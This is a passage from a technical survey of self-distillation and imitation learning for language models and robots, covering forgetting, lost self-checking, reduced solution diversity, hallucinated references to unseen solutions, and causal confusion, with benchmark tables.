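OPSD requires written solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) proposed a variant, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), that requires only a way to test answers. The student attempts each question several times. The teacher's prompt then includes a correct attempt at the same question, if there is one, or the feedback on the failed attempt, such as a division-by-zero error message. As in OPSD, the teacher scores the student's tokens.

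In one example, the student is asked for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. Its code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student did to the tokens that set the end of the range, but to almost no others. GRPO would have penalised every token in the program equally.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with a carefully tuned GRPO on undergraduate science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. After about five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two GRPO versions, but in biology GRPO scored higher with both models tested.

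On programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the student's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The students were trained and tested on the same 131 problems, although the final test included checks that were not used in training. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the students would solve new problems.

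SDPO relies on the model's ability to learn from what is in its prompt. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small older model. A large model does not guarantee good results, however. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried SDPO with a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a coding benchmark, and got 26.3% with feedback and 30.4% without it.

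### Demonstrations, and how much the student forgets

Training a model on a new task often damages its existing abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing it, called SDFT. The teacher is shown an expert's response to the student's prompt and is asked to answer in its own way. The student again practises on its own answers.

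They first checked that a demonstration makes the model a good teacher. On a benchmark of tool requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the correct tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The informed model also stayed closer to the original model than one fine-tuned on the demonstrations did. Its KL divergence was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model, so learning from it should disturb the student's other abilities less.

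Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three tasks in turn. With SDFT, it learned each new task and could still do the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on a task dropped as soon as it started the next.

They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. No amount of reasoning could produce these facts, but the student can still follow its teacher by memorising them, because the regions that an earthquake affected are the same every time the question comes up. The code for door 1 in Poisoned Doors can be memorised in the same way.

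Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after their programming experiment, using tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and open-ended requests. The average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO, to 41.8 with GRPO, and to 41.4 after fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers. SDPO caused the least forgetting, but the differences are small. Creative writing scores fell with all three methods, from 13.7 to 11.1 in SDPO's case.

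Other researchers are more cautious. Robert and Qader warn that the teacher's detailed signal can degrade the student's earlier abilities. *iSDFT* (2026) criticizes SDFT for using the teacher's distribution as the entire target, and calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice". *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds in theory that self-distillation and fine-tuning differ little on a single task, and that self-distillation involves a tradeoff between accuracy on that task and retention of earlier abilities.

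The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The large losses appear in competition mathematics, which depends on thousands of tokens of reasoning. The tests that showed little forgetting do not depend on such long reasoning.

### Why an informed teacher does not check

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing a solution changes the way a model writes. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, on 100 problems that it solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. They counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

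| What the model read besides the problem | Correct | Tokens | Hesitation words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

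The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the answers did not just get shorter. The words also became rarer within them.

A phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" makes a model more likely to check its work next, which is useful when it may have made a mistake, even though the phrase itself does not advance the proof. A teacher that has read the solution has no need to check, so it gives such phrases a low probability on every problem. The student learns the average of these probabilities, which is also low. Kim and colleagues found unusually large disagreements between teacher and student at these words, with a KL divergence 6.8 times the average for one form of "Hmm".

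An earlier experiment shows that expressing doubt can help a model recover from a mistake. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, cut failed attempts short, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. The phrase gave no information about the error, yet about 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. Without the phrase, almost none of the attempts cut 90% of the way through recovered. But much of the doubt in ordinary reasoning is unnecessary. In models trained to reason at length, only about a quarter of the corrections prompted by doubt alone came when the model was on a wrong path.

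Kim and colleagues tested whether a student loses anything by copying the confident style. They fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 correct answers, which it had written unaided in one version and with the full solution in view in the other.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unaided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
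| Solution-guided answers | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every answer in both sets was correct, so filtering for correctness would not have prevented this. But the guided answers were also much shorter, about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000, so the comparison does not show that the lack of doubt caused the damage.

Kim and colleagues therefore ran a causal test without any informed teacher. They trained the model with GRPO but penalized each of the ten words wherever it appeared, even in a correct answer. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the harm, but because the penalty also shortened the reasoning, the test does not show that suppressing doubt accounts for all of it. The smaller drop may also mean that the model expresses doubt in ways the ten words don't cover.

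The same harm appears when the student practises on its own answers. The teacher can then respond to the student's mistakes, but it has still seen the solution, so it isn't uncertain about the answer. Kim and colleagues ran SDPO with full solutions on 14,000 mathematics problems. The DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while training with GRPO instead raised it from 54.7 to 56.0. Qwen3-8B's score fell by 12% and Qwen3-1.7B's by 46%.

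One of the AIME problems is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. The rows, read as three-digit numbers, must add up to 999, and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, must add up to 99. This requires the digits in each column to add up to 9 and the digits in the top row to add up to 8. The model trained with SDPO derived both requirements but used only the first when counting, multiplying ten choices for each column to get 1,000. The model trained with GRPO applied both, checked its result on several examples, and gave the correct answer, 45.

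Prompting the teacher to reason in detail and express as much uncertainty as possible helped only a little. Hesitation words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, still far below 182.5, and most of the damage remained. A student can also learn to cite a solution it was never shown, which is called leakage, but it can stop checking its work even without leakage.

Updating the teacher can make the problem worse. When Kim and colleagues slowly updated the teacher to follow the student, each became more confident by learning from the other, and scores fell further than with a frozen teacher. But in Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, a slowly updated teacher did slightly better than a frozen one (49.3% against 48.8%), while a teacher that immediately copied the student reached only 36.1%.

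### Thinking models and instruction-tuned models

OPSD carries the most risk for thinking models, which reason at length before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied it to five such models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families. Accuracy on AIME and HMMT problems fell by up to 17% in relative terms. The loss grew with the amount of information only the teacher had, and it was largest when the models could write long answers, which is where thinking models otherwise gain most. OPSD more reliably helped instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and usually answer more directly.

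Kaur and colleagues also used a larger model as the teacher. It improved the thinking models when it had not seen the solution, but giving it the solution reversed those gains. Self-teaching therefore cannot be the only source of the harm.

When a student had begun to reconsider its work, the informed teacher penalised words that the same teacher supported when it had not seen the solution. After training, the students checked, backtracked and hedged less, even allowing for the length of their answers.

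These losses seem to contradict the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported on the same kind of mathematics. In their setup, the student Qwen3 model answered with its optional thinking mode off, while the teacher scored those answers with thinking mode on. The teacher could therefore favour more reasoning than the student was using, even though the teacher had seen the answer. When Kim and colleagues repeated this setup with Qwen3-1.7B, the student's answers grew longer and its scores rose at first, then steadily fell. With thinking mode on for both, scores fell from the start.

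Zhao and colleagues stopped after 100 steps and report that training for longer can cause performance to collapse. They also used smaller batches and a method that changes fewer weights, so each step had less effect on the model. Their gains are therefore compatible with the later losses, because when the teacher thinks more than its student, a short run can help before the loss of checking outweighs the benefit.

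### Fewer different solutions

A student can get better on its first try and worse when it is allowed several. Pass@16 measures the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 20% of its attempts. Its pass@16 is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97%

If training makes a model solve three of ten problems every time and the other seven never, its first-try success rises from 20% to 30%, but its pass@16 falls to 30%. Researchers who looked only at first-try success would think the model had improved.

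An informed teacher encourages this narrowing. A problem may have several good solutions, but the teacher has seen one and tends to favour the steps that lead to it. Robert and Qader call the narrowing "collapse" and consider it the field's main failure, but they note that it also occurs without privileged information.

Kim and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Under SDPO, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024, and its pass@16 fell by more. On the easier AMC 2023, accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. In the DeepSeek model, the average entropy of the next token fell from 0.38 to 0.25 with SDPO but rose to 0.40 with GRPO. Kaur and colleagues likewise found that a teacher with privileged information left thinking models with fewer points where several continuations were plausible. Lower entropy alone could just mean that the model chooses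 its words more consistently, so pass@16 is more direct evidence.

The loss matters most when answers are easy to test. A programmer who generates 16 candidate programs and tests them all needs only one to pass. The loss also hampers later reinforcement learning, which cannot reward a correct answer that the model no longer produces.

### Where the method still helps

SDPO also shortened answers in chemistry, but its scores rose there. Hübotter and colleagues compare two answers to one chemistry question. The GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, repeated its reasoning and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model used 764 and got it right. They conclude that SDPO removes superficial reasoning, which seems right for that question. In the grid problem, though, the longer answer was correct.

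Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to *task coverage*, the range of problems the model must handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions come from the same six. A student can learn a reliable procedure for each type, which leaves it with little uncertainty. Much of what the teacher reads is then recoverable from the question. The mathematics set contains 14,000 varied problems, and the competition tests add types that the student has not practised.

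To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score began to fall behind GRPO's, while GRPO's answers grew longer as the problems became more varied.

On competition problems outside the training set, models trained with GRPO scored higher the more problems they had trained on. SDPO lowered these scores most when the training set was smallest, which is also when its training scores were best. Even with all 14,000 training problems, the SDPO model scored lower than it had before training. Training on a narrow set of problems is therefore safe only if the model will later be used on a similarly narrow set.

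The method is thus most promising for tasks that recur in much the same form, such as calling a known set of tools, and for facts that the student can memorise. It suits instruction-tuned models better than thinking models. An engineer training a general reasoning model would need to test it on unfamiliar problems during training, with the full token budget and several attempts at each, because the training score can keep rising while performance on such problems falls.

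## Students that claim knowledge they do not have

A student that learns from a better-informed teacher's writing can learn to state facts it has no way of knowing. Suppose the Thursday forecaster writes a short report with each forecast. In 60 of the 100 weeks with similar Mondays, it reports that a front moved south on Wednesday and puts the chance of rain at 95%. In the other 40, it reports that the front stayed north and puts the chance at 5%. A student that learns to write these reports on Monday will state what the front did on Wednesday, which is still two days away.

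The student will not learn to write that it doesn't know, because the teacher never has a reason to write that. The best imitator writes the first report 60% of the time and the second 40%. Those are the right probabilities, but a reader sees only one report. After writing that the front moved south, the student forecasts a 95% chance of rain, as the teacher always did after those words. Yet it rains on 59% of these Saturdays, whichever report the student writes. The student's expected squared error is 0.44, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting 59% and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

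Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, described this problem in language models that learn from human demonstrations. Let h be a fact that the demonstrator knew and the model does not. The ideal imitator gives a text the probability

P(text) = Σₕ P(text | h) P(h)

Sampling from this average is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random and then writing as if that value had been observed, so the imitator's text is as confident as the demonstrator's even though it relies on a guess about h.

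Gao calls the imitator miscalibrated in how it acts, even though its probabilities for whole texts are correct. A person who already knows something doesn't ask about it, so a model imitating that person won't ask either, even when it doesn't know. This can happen even when no fact is hidden, since a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely. A model that knows more than its demonstrator will instead gather information it doesn't need. Gao thinks the worst part is that nothing in the text shows which facts were guesses.

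### Guessing and memorizing

Sampling many reports can correct a student that has learned the right average, because the forecasts in them average to 59%.

This doesn't work if the student has memorized individual weeks. Suppose it remembers that the front moved south after one particular Monday, and now gives that outcome a 99% probability after any similar Monday. Its probabilities are wrong as well as its tone, and more samples only repeat the same claim. Its cross-entropy on new weeks is 1.85 nats, compared with 0.67 for a student that gives the front a 60% chance of moving south.

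Asking the same new question repeatedly can help tell these students apart. Varied answers suggest that the student is guessing from an average, while the same false answer every time suggests memorization or another source of overconfidence.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tests what happens when a language model trains on answers it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, 170 times with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. When they asked where Benedict is, for example, the model named states such as Louisiana instead of Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

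The model learned the unknown facts slowly. It did best on held-out questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and the unknown facts had become harmful. When they made up half the data, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. A simple formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy:

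accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the dataset, so memorizing an unknown half costs about four points.

Much of the damage was to knowledge the model already had. Before fine-tuning, it consistently answered the easiest test questions correctly. After training only on unknown facts, it still answered 95.6% of them correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data.

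Gekhman and colleagues think the model probably learned a habit of answering without grounds. Their accuracy scores can't rule out that the new facts overwrote old ones instead. They also tested only one model, on questions with short answers.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, provide more direct evidence of a guessing habit. They trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while half the answers to unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's prediction came to 50% B and 50% C, even when the right answer was A or D. This is policy averaging over all the unfamiliar questions, since the model can't match each one to its answer.

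*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sun et al., 2025) suggests a further cause, which is that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts. A model that has memorized "Hubbard County" as the location of one place might then name it as the location of others. The paper also criticizes earlier studies for mixing different types of knowledge in training and for testing mainly on questions answered from memory. The link between new facts and false answers is therefore better supported than any single explanation for it.

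### Citing a solution that was never there

Yang and colleagues found that students trained with OPSD cite a reference solution, although only the teacher's prompt contains one. One problem asked whether a sample mean was within a dollar of the population mean. The student assumed there were nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values". After working out an answer, it claimed that this invented solution gave a different one and began to re-examine its work.

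Yang and colleagues counted such references over 100 training steps, and the count rose throughout. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. They also tried two narrower training targets. Leakage was worst when the student learned only the teacher's most likely token and mildest when the loss covered only the student's own most likely token, but it rose in both cases.

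The timing doesn't prove that leakage caused the decline, because a student that stops checking its work would also lose accuracy. OPSD still raised the model's average score on five benchmarks that combine images and text from 51.5% to 52.5%, while GRPO raised it to 53.9%.

### Can gradient noise explain leakage?

Yang and colleagues trace leakage to the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the student's weights. As before, p is the teacher's output after reading one particular solution, p̄ is its average over all possible solutions, and q is the student's output. For forward KL, the gradient in a single case is

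−Σₖ pₖ ∇log qₖ = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ∇log qₖ − Σₖ (pₖ − p̄ₖ) ∇log qₖ

The term with p̄ₖ alone pulls the student toward the teacher's average. The term with pₖ − p̄ₖ depends on the particular solution, and it averages to zero because pₖ averages to p̄ₖ.

In the rain forecast example, each training case moves the student's log-odds in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the student is at 20%, the average push is 0.39 upward, so training makes quick progress. At 59%, 60 Mondays push the student up by 0.36 each and 40 push it down by 0.54 each. Both add up to 21.6, so they cancel, although no single push is zero.

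The expected gradient is therefore the same as if the student trained directly on the average. Yang and colleagues accept this, but argue that the noise may not cancel in practice because each update changes the starting point for the next. They think the noise accumulates and the student ends up storing links between problems and their solutions. They don't prove this last step, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

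Ordinary training is noisy too. Thursday's forecasts vary less around 59% than the actual weather does, so they push the student around less. If noise with a mean of zero were enough to cause memorization, ordinary labels would cause more of it than a teacher's forecasts do. Larger batches and smaller steps also reduce the effect of noise, and Yang and colleagues used a learning rate for OPSD ten times the one they used for GRPO. (Their appendix concedes that the formula they give for the size of the noise leaves out some terms.)

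The student also had little opportunity to benefit from memorizing solutions. The main experiments used 256 problems per step from a dataset of about 123,000, so 100 steps covered 25,600 problems. If the problems were shuffled in the usual way, the student would have seen each one at most once in those steps. Memorizing a problem's solution could not have reduced the loss later in the same 100 steps, yet leakage was already rising.

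A simpler explanation is that the teacher sometimes mentions the reference solution because its prompt always contains one. These mentions are then part of the average p̄, so the supposedly harmless term of the gradient trains the student to produce them. A student that learned the average perfectly would cite a nonexistent solution wherever the teacher would cite the real one. This fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that the prompt template accounted for more of the gap between teacher and student than the content of the solution did.

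Counting references to a solution can't show which of these explanations is right. A better test would compare the student's claims about the solution with the solution itself. If its claims about training problems were right more often than its own reasoning could explain, that would be evidence of memorization.

### Why other experiments look different

In *CEPO*, Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026) say leakage is why OPSD made their models worse. They trained two models on geometry problems for 50 steps, with a teacher that had read only the final answer. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 39.7% to 35.0% in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 58.4% to 56.2% in the 4-billion-parameter one. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the leakage from the drop in scores. GRPO, which has no informed teacher, also lowered the larger model's score, to 57.4%. Here too, the run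 was short enough that the models may not have seen any problem twice.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) reports better results with a different form of OPSD. The models learned to use software tools for customer service and travel planning. The teacher received information from a stronger model's successful attempt, such as the tools that model had called. The student's objective combined a reward for completing the task with a reverse KL penalty for differing from the teacher.

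During training, words that referred to the privileged information, such as "hint", had a very high KL. Penaloza and colleagues therefore penalized frequent use of these words, but this made little difference to final performance. OPSD raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in travel planning from 23.6% to 37.5%, compared with 27.5% for reinforcement learning alone.

| | Yang and colleagues | Heakl and colleagues | Penaloza and colleagues |
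|---|---|---|---|
| Task | reasoning about images and text | geometry | tool use over several turns |
| What the teacher reads | a worked solution | the final answer | a stronger model's tool calls, or hints based on them |
| Reward in the OPSD objective | no | no | yes |
| Evidence about leakage | number of references to a solution | lower benchmark scores | high KL on words such as "hint", and the effect of penalizing them |

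These results are compatible. In customer service, the student can often use a tool to look up customer details it lacks, so it can recover much of what the teacher reads. The reward also discourages the student from inventing an order number, because doing so makes the task fail. But adding a reward may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues combined OPSD with GRPO, the model averaged 52.9%, still below GRPO alone. Task success is also an imperfect measure of leakage, since a student can mention a nonexistent hint and still complete the task.

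### Teaching a student to admit ignorance

The most direct remedy is to change the target wherever the student lacks the fact. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the student and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The table shows the outcomes per 100 test questions, calculated from their results.

| Training answers | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
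|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Original | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the new labels prevented about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 correct ones. This is an improvement if a false answer does more harm than no answer.

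"I don't know" labels have to match what the model being trained knows. Kang and colleagues trained one model to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and another with the same number of these labels placed at random. The first model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar, while the second gave it equally often regardless of familiarity. Labels made for one model could therefore teach a better-informed one to withhold facts it knows.

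Reinforcement learning can reward abstaining instead. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but learned to abstain when abstaining scored zero. Under the second scheme, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%, because 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0. An engineer can move this threshold by changing the penalty for wrong answers.

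Filtering out unknown facts avoids most of the damage from long training. Gekhman and colleagues found little difference between stopping early and training for 50 passes once those facts were removed. Early stopping without filtering worked about as well and takes much less computation, since classifying their full dataset required more than 15 million model answers. But the best time to stop may differ between tasks, and filtering leaves no examples that teach the model to abstain.

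A filter can also be too strict. With early stopping, a model trained only on facts it answered reliably scored 40.5%, while one trained on facts it answered correctly some of the time scored 43.6%. It makes sense to remove the facts a model never gets right but keep those it sometimes gets right.

Penalizing words such as "hint" is easy, but it doesn't address the student's habit of claiming knowledge it doesn't have. In the problem about sample means, a student that had learned to avoid the words "reference solution" could still assume that there were nine prices, and the reader would have one less clue that it had made the number up.

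## Students that follow misleading cues

If a student's input lacks the information its teacher acted on, training favours anything else in the input that predicts the teacher's action. Such a cue can predict the action correctly in nearly all the recordings and still fail in use, often because the student's own behaviour changes how the cue relates to the correct action.

### An effect mistaken for a cause

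*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two students learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well, but the student that sees the light drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is on. That rule works in the recordings because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. On the road, the light stays off until the student brakes, so the student has no cue to start braking.

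In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues object that nothing is hidden in such examples, because the student sees everything that influenced the driver. They credit the point to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), which attributes the failure to feedback, where a student's actions change what it sees next. This failure therefore doesn't require a better-informed teacher, but such a teacher makes it more likely. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian the student's camera can't see, as the original expert in *LEAD* did, the light may be the only thing in the picture that predicts the braking.

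De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the student's input. In the games, the previous action was shown as a small number in a corner of the screen. Students with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as students without it, or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than students without the extra input, but played worse.

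The same pattern appears in results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from an experiment in the video game GTA V, where one student also received the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Testing on more held-out recordings would not reveal that the student relies on a misleading cue, because the cue predicts the correct action in those recordings too. An engineer has to either let the student drive or change only the suspect input. If switching on the dashboard light makes the student brake on an empty road, the student is relying on the light.

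The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to search for the inputs that really matter:

1. Split the input into n separate factors. For the games, a network compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network to imitate the expert while randomly hiding some factors and telling the network which ones. It thereby learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible selections, about a billion if n = 30.
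3. Try out some of these policies, either by letting them act and recording their total reward or by asking the expert about situations in which they disagree.
4. Estimate from the results how much each factor helps, and keep the best selection.

With rewards, this recovered most of the lost performance on the two control tasks after tens of attempts. It also worked on the games, where asking the expert did not. The method depends on the factors being properly separated, and the results got worse when de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task.

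Removing a misleading cue also doesn't give the student the information the expert acted on. With the dashboard covered, a student still can't see a hidden pedestrian, so imitation can at best teach it to brake about as often as the expert did in similar-looking scenes.

### Copying the last action

A student can rely on its previous action even if no indicator light displays it. Suppose a car waits 20 seconds at a red light and then drives for 20 seconds, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong in only one of the 400 frames, the one in which the driver sets off, but a student that follows this rule will never set off.

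Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the student can work out past actions from its observations. Two successive camera frames are often enough for that. But the student may also need both frames to tell how fast something is moving, so the same input provides both the missing information and the shortcut.

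Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. The teachers had access to the full state, while the students saw only the positions of the joints. To detect whether a policy was copying its own past actions, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. For a hopping robot, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the teacher and 0.0011 for the student, so the student's actions were much more repetitive. The same was true of the other five robots. Some students trained to run never started moving.

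To discourage copying, they trained an adversary, a separate network that predicts the previous action from the student's internal features, and penalised the student when the prediction succeeded. Since successive actions are similar, removing all information about the previous action would also remove information about the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the student's features lose only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide. The full method also limits how much information the features can carry. The table shows the total reward for three of the robots. In DAgger, the on-policy method in the table, the teacher labels situations that the student has reached.

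| | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, one frame | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Student, two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Student, two frames and adversary | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Teacher | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The second frame was useful here despite the copying. On Hopper, adding only the adversary raised the reward from 293 to 683, but it also made the student's error on held-out recordings about ten times as large. Choosing the student with the lower held-out error would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lower reward. The method brought no significant improvement on image inputs.

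The problem persists in robotics. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding past ones often hurts performance. It says that a long history contains irrelevant patterns other than past actions, and uses a vision-language model to pick out a few meaningful moments from that history.

### Hidden common causes

Sometimes a hidden fact influences both the teacher's action and how well that action turns out. Statisticians call such a fact a confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a student that learns to drive from drone footage. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver could see.

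In their numerical version, the driver can work out which of two actions is right from the traffic and the tail light together, but the traffic alone gives no information about it. The driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. In the footage, the driver takes each action half the time whatever the traffic looks like. Any student that sees only the traffic earns 0.5, including one that copies these frequencies perfectly. The loss comes entirely from the missing information, so a better training method could not reduce it.

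Zhang and colleagues prove when a student can match the teacher's results despite hidden facts. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then delete the arrows that leave the action X. The student needs a set Z of its own inputs such that, in the remaining diagram,

X and the reward Y are independent given Z

If such a set exists, copying the frequencies P(X | Z) gives the student the teacher's distribution of rewards. If none exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success, although the student can sometimes still succeed because of the particular probabilities in the data.

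A hidden fact is therefore harmless if it affects the teacher's action but has no other connection with the reward. If a driver accelerates harder when a favourite song is on the radio, the student can copy the average acceleration and get the same results without hearing the song. The tail light doesn't meet this condition because it also indicates which action is safe. Thursday's forecast doesn't meet it for the organiser of the fair because it affects the booking and is also related to Saturday's weather.

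A confounder can be hidden from the teacher too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the two cases separately because they need different remedies. Swamy and colleagues' paper on noise concerns disturbances that neither the teacher nor the student chose, such as a steady wind that pushes a pilot's quadcopter off course. The wind moves the aircraft left and also turns its recorded heading left, so a student may conclude that an aircraft on the left should turn further left.

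A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Let the position be s = z + w, where z is the part that was already settled before the gust and w is the effect of the gust, with equal variance and no correlation between them. The pilot tries to correct half of the error, but the gust also changes the recorded action:

a = −0.5s + w

An ordinary regression of a on s gives a slope of −0.5 + Var(w)/Var(s) = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the student learns not to correct. The gust does not affect the earlier position z, so z is what economists call an instrument. Dividing the covariance of a and z by the covariance of s and z gives −0.5, the slope of the pilot's real rule.

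Swamy and colleagues developed two versions of this method for neural networks. Both did better than behaviour cloning on three simulated tasks and nearly matched the expert on two of them, given enough data. When data is plentiful, a large difference between the method's policy and an ordinary clone's suggests a disturbance of this kind. Persistent disturbances are harder to remove, because the student needs an older position, which predicts the current one less well. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to confounders that act over several time steps and adds a test for finding a valid instrument.

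An instrument can remove the wind from the recordings, but it can't tell the student what the tail light showed.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A student that can remember its actions may also draw false conclusions from them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A student trained on the teacher's games learns that the prize is in whichever box the player chooses. As a prediction about the teacher, this is correct:

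P(prize left | teacher chose left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

When the student plays, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks the left box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is there. But its choice had nothing to do with the prize:

P(prize left | student chose left) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the student has to treat its own action as an intervention, which can change what happens next but is not evidence about what was already true.

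The error can outlast repeated failures. In another of their examples, a player repeatedly chooses one of five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which arm is best, but chooses it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A student that mistakes its own choice for the teacher's therefore counts that choice as six-to-one evidence for the chosen arm over any other. A failure to pay out is only three-to-one evidence against it. These are the resulting beliefs after one pull, starting from 20% for each arm:

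| Result of the pull | Belief that this arm is best, with the student's choice counted as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

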